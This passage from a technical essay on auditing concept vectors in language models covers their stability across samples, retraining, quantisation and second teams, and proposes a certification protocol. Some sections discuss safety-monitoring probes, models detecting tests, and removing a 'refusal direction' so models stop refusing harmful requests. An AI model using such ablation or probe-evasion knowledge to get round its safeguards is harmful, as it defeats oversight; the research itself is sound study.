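Each half of the evaluation data had seven or eight topics, so k multiplies 7.5 topics, not 15 or 25.

| Case | Agreement between halves | k | Topics needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
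| English, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Hausa, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.762 | 2.8 | 21 |
| Yoruba, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.399 | 14 | 100 |
| Yoruba, Gemma 4 E2B | 0.101 | 80 | 600 |

Said and colleagues did not make the projections in the last two columns, which are calculated from their figures and assume that errors behave like independent noise. The projections are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the agreement of 0.399 runs from 0.207, which would require about 260 topics, to 0.591, which would require about 50. For the agreement of 0.101, the upper end of the interval would require about 160 topics, and the lower end is negative, so the formula gives no answer for it.

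The team has to add new topics because more pairs on the same topics remove only part of the noise. The difference between the two activations in a pair contains the effect of sentiment, an effect of the topic that all pairs on that topic share, and an effect specific to that pair. Writing more pairs on a topic averages out only the last of these. Suppose the shared topic effects cause half of the noise in the case with an agreement of 0.399. Fourteen times as many pairs on the same number of topics would raise the agreement to 0.55, and an unlimited number would raise it to 0.57. Achieving the same fourteenfold increase by adding new topics would raise it to 0.9.

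Writers may matter in the same way. Three people wrote the native texts in each language, and each covered a separate block of topics, so nobody can separate a topic's effect from its writer's. A random half of the topics will usually include texts by all three. If their habits of expression affect the vector, they will usually affect both halves, and vectors from new writers' messages would agree less well than the table suggests. A team could test this by having two people write about every topic and comparing the vectors from each person's texts.

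### New writers and sources

For Hausa and Yoruba, Said and colleagues had three other versions of the messages: human translations of the English pairs, machine translations of the English pairs, and the native texts machine-translated into English and back. They compared the vector from each version with the vector from the native texts in fifteen combinations of model, language and readout position. The median cosine was 0.338 for the human translations, 0.398 for the machine translations and 0.756 for the native texts translated into English and back.

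The human translations provide no clear evidence of a different direction. None of the intervals for the shortfall, meaning how far the observed cosine fell below the one expected from the split-half figures, excluded zero. The machine translations do provide evidence, since the interval excluded zero in seven of the fifteen combinations, although the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons and the combinations share texts. For Hausa in the smallest Gemma model, the expected cosine was 0.77 and the observed cosine was 0.52. Dividing the observed cosine by the expected one gives about 0.68, an angle of 47 degrees, as an estimate of the cosine that would remain with unlimited data. An auditor who translates an English test set by machine may therefore be measuring something noticeably different from what native speakers' messages would show.

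The vectors from the native and back-translated texts had a higher cosine than expected in all fifteen combinations. The back-translated texts are reworded copies of the native ones, so the two vectors share much of their sampling error, as two teams' vectors do when the teams use the same concept images. Translating the examples doesn't create a new source, and using a paraphrasing tool probably doesn't either.

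### Retrained models

Training a network again from a different random seed gives its layers new coordinates, so the cosine between the two networks' concept vectors is meaningless. Researchers have to compare the vectors' effects instead, for example whether moving along them raises or lowers the output.

In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a small convolutional network that detects atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in ten-second stretches of an electrocardiogram. They trained the network five times on the same data, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training batches. In each copy they computed TCAV scores at three depths for three concepts: irregular heartbeat timing, abnormal beats, and distance in time from a rhythm change. They built the vectors only from stretches without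 atrial fibrillation, so that a vector couldn't simply encode the diagnosis.

They counted a result as replicated if it was significant and had the same direction in the original network and all four retrained ones. They counted it as reversed if it was significant in the original and significant in the opposite direction in at least one retrained network. Of the nine results, they report three as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. By their rule only two replicated, because the third wasn't significant in the original network. In those two results, irregular timing and abnormal beats each raised the output at the earliest depth. At the final depth, distance from a rhythm change had a significant effect in the original network, with a p-value below 0.001, but two retrained networks showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

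This is rather weak evidence about how common reversals are. It comes from one small architecture and one database of 84 recordings, and it appeared in a broad computing journal whose reviewers missed the miscounted replication. The significance tests compare 200 refits within each network, so even a tiny departure from the neutral score is significant. For the retrained networks, the paper reports only directions, so some reversals may be between scores just above and just below neutral. If the network's final stage is a single linear layer, every vector at the final depth has a score of exactly 0 or 1, as in the last block of ResNet-50. The study does show that a result can pass a significance test and a check for the obvious confounder and still change direction on retraining, which is all that Jennah and colleagues claim.

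Larger studies of training seeds exist for language models, but they compare accuracies and answers, not concept vectors. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Probes for seven properties, including sentiment and parts of speech, reached similar scores across seeds. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed much less, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Retraining may therefore change what a model does while leaving a concept just as easy for a probe to detect, which would fit the reversals in the heart-rhythm network. However, the models are tiny by current standards, and two of the fifty runs were outliers whose training loss jumped suddenly.

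Models trained from different seeds differ more on unusual inputs, which auditors often use in tests. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared retrained copies of BERT after adapting them to standard language tasks. On most tasks, two copies gave the same answer for more than 90% of ordinary test inputs, and using different seeds for the original training lowered agreement by one or two percentage points. On sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut, the same change lowered agreement from 88% to 82%.

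Whether an audit finding needs to hold after retraining depends on the claim. If an audit finds that a deployed hiring model uses gender, but a retrained copy that nobody deploys does not, the copy is evidence against the claim that the training procedure produces models that use gender. It is not evidence against the finding about the deployed model.

### Updated and compressed models

A developer usually updates a model by training it further, which preserves its coordinates to some extent. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a distilled model that another company had trained on reasoning texts written by a stronger model. The probes' training prompts came from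 XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. A separate test used OR-Bench, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful.

| | Distilled models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the difference of means | 31–35° | 17–34° |
| Change in AUROC, XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC, OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

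A rotation of 35 degrees is a cosine of 0.82, so a rule requiring at least 0.9 between versions would have rejected the vector, even though the old probe worked about as well as before. Part of the rotation is probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. The angle therefore shows how far the activations shifted in general and is a poor guide to whether a particular probe still works.

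At a fixed threshold, however, the probes' classifications changed. The probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts in the base models, and between 38% and 68% in the distilled models. A monitoring team that reuses a probe after an update therefore has to reset the threshold. The study covers only Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models and one distillation method, and the small changes in AUROC don't prove that nothing was lost.

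A probe can also perform worse even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe fitted under the original prompt had an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.83 under that prompt. The score fell to between 0.16 and 0.73 after prompt tuning or prefix tuning, which train artificial inputs that are placed before the text. Padding of the same length lowered the score by a similar amount, so some of the loss may come from the extra tokens. An auditor should therefore record the prompt along with the model version.

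Companies often quantise a model before deployment, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed vectors for sentiment and answer length at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 8-bit vectors had cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors had cosines of 0.945 to 0.990. These figures exclude sampling error because the examples were the same at each precision. For most audits, sampling error will be much larger than the effect of 8-bit storage.

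*One Vector or Many?* (2026) found that steering away from toxicity also works under both kinds of compression. But in one version of its method, any refit changed the average push a lot, even at full precision. A team measuring the effect of compression should first refit at unchanged precision to see how much the vector changes from refitting alone.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), however, found less agreement when it compared how similar the vectors for different emotions are to each other at 16 and at 8 bits. The two patterns of similarity had a correlation of only 0.215 in Mistral 7B and 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B. This needn't contradict the high cosines, because a cosine of 0.99 still allows an angle of 8 degrees. That can change which of two emotions is closer to a third when both are almost equally close. The paper describes the result as a pilot, but it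 is a reason not to assume that compression preserves comparisons between concepts just because it barely changes each vector.

Compressing a model can change its behaviour even when its concept vectors stay the same. Bhandari and Wade found that 4-bit storage cut Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 0.545 to 0.365 before any steering. A claim that a model uses a concept therefore needs to be retested on the compressed version.

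### A second team

A team that starts from a published description has to make choices that the description leaves open. Noël faced this when he rechecked two studies of whether models detect that they are being tested, one by Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues and one by Archit Manek. Although the data files for both were public, to match the published numbers he had to work out which tokens to drop, how lines ended in the prompt file and whether to cut long prompts short. With these settings right, the scores of three out of four models matched to within 0.002. He then scored twelve versions of the procedure that all fit the published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single source and over ten times the share due to the model.

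Noël's analysis supported one of the two main claims. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.600 between the score and model size, which fell only to 0.561 when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer. Manek had reported that the best layer shifts with model size. But when Noël resampled the test items for one model at a time, the best layer moved across a quarter of the network in the median case and 83% in the worst, so the data can't show whether such a shift exists.

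The two studies also disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use and built a vector from each of the 36 combinations. Across four models of one family, the score correlated positively with size for 21 combinations and negatively for 15. Both published correlations lie within the range he found. Each team could presumably keep repeating its own result with its own wording without discovering that the wording had produced it. Under an assumption he calls charitable, Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine wordings, whereas current studies use one.

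*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to replicate a published finding that a language model chooses a rhyme word before it writes the line. On small open models, the paper reproduced the shape of the original curve but not the internal features that were supposed to explain it. The original study did not report steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to guess them. They also noticed that steering often placed the injected word at the start of the line, and that lines that merely repeated this word counted as successes. When they controlled for this, the effect changed sign. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the missing features may exist only in larger ones.

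Tsatsos partly replicated a negative result from Cheng Wang and colleagues, who had found that classifiers based on word counts detect malicious prompts as well as probes do. With new prompts and models, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on XSTest, but on OR-Bench the advantage was as small as 0.03 in one model.

Independent replications of concept-vector findings in language models are few and partial. No published study appears to have had a second team collect its own examples of a concept, build a vector at the same layer of the same model, and compare it with the first team's. This would take a modest amount of work, but an outside team would also need permission to access the model's activations.

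Before comparing their concept vectors, each team should report its own split-half agreement. Suppose these are 0.90 and 0.80 after correction for sample size. If the vectors differ only because of noise, their cosine should be about √(0.90 × 0.80), or 0.85. An observed cosine of 0.80 would be close to that. If the observed cosine were 0.40, the estimate for unlimited data would be only 0.47, so collecting more examples of the same kinds would not make the vectors agree. The teams should then test each vector on the other team's texts. If both vectors still detect the concept, the teams have confirmed that the model's activations contain it, but not that either direction is the right measure of it.

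## What a certified audit finding would have to contain

A second team can check a concept vector only if it can read the model's activations. Developers of proprietary models usually only let outsiders send inputs and see outputs.

### Access to activations

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets auditors only query a model and see its outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Fitting a concept vector requires activations, calculating concept sensitivity also requires gradients, and steering requires a way to change activations while the model runs. As of January 2024, the voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models that Casper and colleagues knew of had relied on queries and limited documentation.

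They argue that queries alone are a weak basis for an audit. The result depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. They suggest that activations could provide stronger assurance. For example, if no classifier can tell from a model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics.

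That example relies heavily on a probe, which can miss information that is there. In practice the probe will usually find it, since a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that somewhere. But finding the information doesn't show that the model uses it. Auditors gain most from white-box access when they can change activations as well as read them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists its advantages: it works for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave. Black-box access is enough for many audits. For example, auditors can edit an application to test directly whether the applicant's gender changes a hiring decision. They need activations when the claim is about the model's internals, or when they can't vary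 the concept cleanly in text.

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets, or weights that others could misuse. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call Google's claim unsubstantiated and describe several ways to reduce the risk of leaks.

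The developer could run the auditors' analysis on its own servers through an API. The auditors would write their code on a fully inspectable mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. The API has to restrict what it returns, because some combinations of internal numbers reveal the weights. For example, a linear step in the network turns an activation a into Wa, so an auditor who records both for d linearly independent activations, where d is the dimension of a, can solve for W. A concept-vector audit could work with just averages over large groups of texts, cosines, and effects on the output. The server would have to refuse averages over very small groups, which reveal nearly as much as single activations.

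Auditors could also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues note that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those staff. This argument is more persuasive for trade secrets than for weights, since every extra person with access to the weights is another possible route for theft.

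Either arrangement can expose the auditors' concept examples to the developer, who could then train the model on them. The two sides should therefore agree on which model version to audit before the auditors bring in their examples.

### An audit built on steering vectors

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, show what an audit with full access can look like. They tested open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four simulated decisions: sentencing a defendant, rating a loan applicant, admitting a student and answering medical exam questions. For each, they measured whether the output depends on gender or race:

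1. Replace explicit mentions of the attribute in the test prompts with neutral wording, or delete them.
2. At the chosen layer, remove each activation's existing component along the steering vector, measured from the average for neutral texts. Every input then starts from the same neutral point.
3. Add λ times the vector, for eleven values of λ between −1 and 1, and run the rest of the model each time.
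4. Fit a straight line to the output as a function of λ. The slope is the sensitivity.

The slope preserves the size of the effect, which a TCAV score discards. If the model should ignore gender, the slope must lie between −ε and ε for some small limit ε. Cyberey and colleagues do not set a value for ε, and they report scores rather than pass or fail results.

They built the vectors from texts unrelated to most of the decisions. For gender, they used sentences written by ChatGPT that contain gender stereotypes. For race, they used tweets and instructions in African American Language with equivalents in mainstream English. Each vector is a weighted difference of means, with more weight on texts that the model associates strongly with one group. They computed a vector at every layer and chose the one that best separated the groups and tracked the model's associations on separate validation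 texts. They didn't use the decisions to choose the layer, so the choice shouldn't inflate the bias scores much, although the sentencing task reuses validation sentences.

The next table shows the results for loan applications. A negative number means the model rated women as bad risks less often than men. The steering scores are in percentage points per unit of λ, and the other scores are differences between groups in percentage points.

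| Model | Gender stated in the prompt | Steering | Steering, vector from a second dataset | First names used almost only by one sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 | −1.8 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen's −1.3 and −1.8 are the other way round.)

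Stating the applicant's gender made almost no difference for Llama, but steering had a clear effect. The largest effect was in sentencing. Steering Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, towards "Black" raised its conviction rate by 19.7 points per unit of λ, whereas the rate differed by only 2.9 points between defendants who spoke the two dialects. On admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models.

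The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, because the size of one unit of λ depends on the range of the validation texts. Doubling the vector's length would double the slope without changing the model. The last column is better evidence that the Llama result is real. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the gender in the application with a first name, and names used almost only by one sex produced a gap of 4.3 points. Editing the text therefore revealed the same dependence without access to activations, once the auditors knew which edit to try. Names can also suggest age and ethnicity, so the gap may not be due to gender alone.

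To check for side effects, the researchers measured how much of the variation in the predictions came from credit history, employment and other inputs. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This rules out some damage to the model's reasoning, but it isn't a nuisance test, because steering moves every application in the same direction. A vector that mixed gender with, say, writing style could shift all the ratings without changing the influence of credit history.

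Their evidence on stability comes from a comparison with a second dataset, in which people wrote as themselves and as someone of another race. This dataset has different writers and topics, as well as a different sample. The cosine between the gender vectors from the two datasets ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. For the race vectors, it was 0.68 to 0.84 in three models and 0.58 in Saul-7B, where the two vectors came from different layers.

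The scores varied more than one might expect from these cosines. Saul-7B's score for convictions fell from 19.7 to 4.6 with the second vector, and Llama's small race score on admissions changed from −0.15 to 0.25. With a limit of 2 points, Ministral would fail the loan audit with one gender vector and pass it with the other. The cause is hard to determine because the datasets differ in both source and sample. Measuring split-half agreement within each dataset would show how much of the disagreement is sampling error.

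### What standards and laws ask for

Measurement scientists have well-developed rules for this kind of disagreement. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) is the first part of ISO 5725, an international series of standards. It splits accuracy into trueness, meaning how close the average of many results is to the true value, and precision, meaning how close the results are to one another. Repeatability and reproducibility are the two extremes of precision, with the smallest and the largest spread of results. The basic model for a single result y is

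y = m + B + e

where m is the general mean, B is the bias of the particular laboratory and e is random error. Repeating a measurement in one laboratory reveals the spread of e but not of B. If e has a standard deviation of 0.5 and B one of 1.2, a laboratory working alone would see a spread of 0.5, whereas results from different laboratories would have a spread of √(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.3.

Treating the loan audit's two datasets as two laboratories gives a rough estimate of B for steering scores. Across the four models, the differences between the paired scores imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for a single score. Two scores would therefore differ by up to about 2.1 points in 95% of cases, which is more than either of Qwen's scores. Four pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, but even this one would be useful in an audit report. ISO states that a difference between a result and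 a specified value doesn't establish a real deviation if random error could explain it. By that rule, Ministral's score of 2.4 doesn't establish that the model exceeds a limit of 2.

BSI, the British standards body, says in its 2023 edition of ISO 5725-1 that the ISO 5725 series is mainly for organisations that develop standard methods for testing compliance with specifications or regulations. A concept-vector audit would only partly fit that description. ISO 5725-1 covers methods that give a single number on a continuous scale, such as a sensitivity or a cosine, but not a whole vector or a pass-or-fail verdict. It also assumes that everyone measures the identical item, which for a language model means the same version, numerical precision and prompt.

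Trueness is harder to establish than precision because it requires a reference value. ISO accepts a theoretical value, a certified value, a consensus from collaborative experiments or, if none of these is available, the mean of a specified population of measurements. Researchers can know the right answer for a synthetic dataset such as Elements. For a deployed model, they usually have only the mean of several teams' results, and those teams may all have made the same mistake, for example by using the same public images. A certificate could therefore state the precision of a concept-vector finding, but evidence of its trueness would be indirect and have to come from nuisance tests.

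Other standards cover the organisations that test or certify. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to validate their methods, evaluate measurement uncertainty and document the decision rule behind any statement that an item passes or fails. An audit team could follow these requirements, though none is specific to neural networks. ISO/IEC 42006 applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, which are a company's procedures for governing its AI, and a company can obtain this certification without anyone examining a network's activations.

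Laws that call for audits don't fill the gap. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its rules define them by how often the tool selects or favours each group, which an auditor can calculate from the decisions alone. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This could give evaluators access to activations, but the article doesn't set requirements for evidence drawn from them, such as a minimum agreement between samples. Casper and colleagues also cite a report in which NIST, the US standards institute, asks that an explanation of a decision correctly reflect the system's process. A concept vector could help meet that demand, but the auditor would still need a way to test whether it does.

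### What a finite experiment can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, propose a general theory of such tests. (This is a different group from the one that developed GCAV.) They define a certificate as a rule that asserts a claim about a network's internals and has at most a probability α of asserting it if it is false. Let D be the average evidence that one experiment provides against the nearest alternative that would make the claim false. The expected number of experiments is then at least

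ln(1/α) / D.

With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300.

Suppose the claim is that removing a certain direction makes a model answer more than 90% of harmful requests without refusing. Each experiment is one request, which the model either refuses or does not. If the true success rate is μ, the nearest false alternative is a rate of exactly 0.9, and

D = μ ln(μ/0.9) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/0.1).

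| True success rate | D | Minimum expected number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 42 |
| 0.97 | 0.037 | 82 |
| 0.94 | 0.010 | 290 |
| 0.91 | 0.0006 | 5,200 |

When the expected result is close to the threshold, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of experiments needed. An auditor who sets the threshold just below the expected result will therefore need a very large number of experiments.

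The auditor keeps a running ratio of how well a mixture of possible success rates predicts the results to how well the best-fitting rate of 0.9 or below predicts them. When the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 here, the auditor certifies the claim. The guarantee holds even if the auditor checks after every experiment and stops as soon as the ratio is high enough. Estimating the success rate alone doesn't provide this guarantee. When He, Wu and colleagues took estimates from 100 prompts at face value, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

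D can also be zero, in which case no number of experiments is enough. The paper describes two networks that compute their outputs differently but give identical outputs at the moment the experimenter reads them. The experimenter can tell them apart by recording one internal unit, but not by running more input–output tests at that moment. This supports the case for white-box access when a claim is about a network's internals.

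He, Wu and colleagues then audited seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Most claims stated that a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carries the answer to a simple task. The researchers searched for candidate sets, ran a pilot, and registered each claim before the live tests, along with a prediction of how many experiments it would need. Of 224 registered claims, they audited 223 and certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 experiments per certificate. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of experiments fell within the predicted range. Every certified set also beat its threshold on new prompts. The other three audited claims remained unsettled after 200,000 experiments each, with success rates of about 0.980 to 0.981 against a threshold of 0.98.

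The count of 220 out of 223 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers registered a claim only if the pilot had already put the success rate above the threshold, and many claims concern the same model and task at different thresholds. They also ran each live audit only once, so these audits don't show how often a repeat would reach the same verdict. Thousands of repeated audits of smaller networks with known answers support the error guarantee. The accurate predictions of the resources each audit would need are more useful to auditors, who could use a pilot in the same way to set a budget.

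One of these audits used concept vectors. For every layer except the last and each of the final five prompt tokens, the researchers took the difference of means between 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. They tried these directions on small samples and registered the best. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, 120 to 200 live experiments per model were enough to certify that removing one of the directions leaves the model refusing fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Across all 572 test requests, the refusal rate fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. (Any reply without a stock refusal phrase in its first twelve tokens counted as not refusing.)

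The guarantee covers the claim that some direction in the candidate list has this effect on requests drawn from those 572. It holds no matter how the researchers found the list, so it gives no information about what another set of 256 instructions would have produced. A second team could find a direction with a cosine of only 0.5 to the first and certify it in the same way. Both certificates would be correct, but neither would justify calling its vector "the refusal direction".

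To certify that a vector doesn't depend on the choice of examples, every trial would have to use new ones. Suppose that in each trial a new team collects examples, fits a vector and checks whether it agrees with a reference vector. If every trial succeeds, certifying with 95% confidence that more than 90% of such teams would agree takes ln 20/ln(1/0.9) teams, which rounds up to 29. Certifying that more than half would agree takes five. A single successful replication is valuable, but it falls far short of either number.

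### A protocol for concept-vector findings

The protocol below combines the statistics, experiments and measurement rules described so far. It is not an existing standard, and its numerical limits are illustrative. The right-hand column gives example entries for an invented audit of a language model that screens job applications.

| Item | What the auditors register | Entry in the invented audit |
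|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could turn out false, about a specific model version, precision and prompt | In version 3.2 at 16 bits, with the deployed prompt, moving activations by the average difference between male and female applicants lowers the interview rate by more than 2 percentage points |
| Access | What the auditors can read and change, and who sees their materials | They can read and change activations on the developer's premises; the developer sees the texts only after the audit |
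| Layer | A selection rule and the data it uses | In a pilot with separate CVs, consider layers with a held-out AUROC of at least 0.9 and take the one where the push changes the interview rate most, compared with random pushes |
| Examples | Their source, their number and what counts as an independent sample | 300 CVs by different people, each in a male and a female version that differ only in name, title and pronouns |
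| Fitting method | Every setting, including readout position and scaling | Difference of means, averaged over tokens, not rescaled |
| Stability target | A minimum agreement | Split-half agreement of at least 0.90 after the Spearman–Brown correction |
| Nuisance tests | A list of attributes and a limit | Sensitivity between −0.1 and 0.1 for CV length, occupation and the ethnicity suggested by the name |
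| Decision rule | A calculation that leads to one verdict | The 95% interval for the drop lies entirely above 2 points, and the drop exceeds that from 99% of equally long random pushes |
| Second team | What it must do independently and what counts as agreement | New CVs, names and editors, with the same layer and fitting method; it meets every limit above, and the two vectors have a cosine of at least 0.80 |
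| Withdrawal | Events that end or suspend the certificate | A new model version, precision or prompt; an error in the materials; a later team that fails the same test |

The team sets the sample size from the pilot. If the total variance of the differences between paired activations is 30 times the squared length of their average, the planning formula gives 270 pairs for an agreement of 0.90, and the team collects 300 to leave a margin. The push is as long as the average difference between the two versions of a CV, so the result, unlike the steering scores, doesn't depend on an arbitrary scale.

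The auditors deposit the selection rule with an independent registry before the pilot, and add the chosen layer before they analyse the 300 CVs. This keeps layer selection from inflating the result. After the analysis, they deposit the texts, code, vectors and individual scores. If the activations have to stay on the developer's servers, the developer must keep version 3.2 running until the second team has finished.

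The next table gives the first team's results and two possible outcomes for the second.

| | First team | Second team, finding passes | Second team, finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between halves | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| After correction | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Largest nuisance sensitivity | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Drop in interview rate, in points (95% interval) | 4.6 (3.4 to 5.8) | 3.9 (2.5 to 5.3) | 1.2 (−0.2 to 2.6) |
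| Drop larger than for 99% of random pushes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosine with the first team's vector | – | 0.86 | 0.52 |

In the passing case, the expected cosine from sampling error alone is about 0.91. The observed 0.86 is slightly lower but above the registered limit, and both intervals lie above 2 points. The certificate should give both teams' figures and the exact claim. It shouldn't include a claim that the company discriminates against women, because the push is artificial and the audit didn't examine real hiring outcomes.

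That certificate lapses when the developer releases version 3.3 or deploys a 4-bit copy. To renew it, the auditors should measure the effect on the interview rate again, not just the angle between the old and new vectors.

In the failing case, noise can't explain the disagreement, because each team's vector is stable. Dividing the observed cosine by the expected 0.91 gives 0.57, so the vectors would still be about 55 degrees apart with unlimited data. Suppose the teams then compare materials and find that the first used old-fashioned names for women and modern ones for men. The first team's vector mixed gender with age, and the team missed this because its nuisance tests didn't include age. It had met every limit it could check alone, so without the second team it would have reported a drop of 4.6 points as an effect of gender.

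The finding is then not certified, and both teams publish their results. This doesn't clear the model, since the second team's interval still includes drops of up to 2.6 points. The auditors can register a new audit that uses fresh CVs and includes age among the nuisances, but they have to report the failed one alongside it. Otherwise a team could keep registering audits until one happened to pass.
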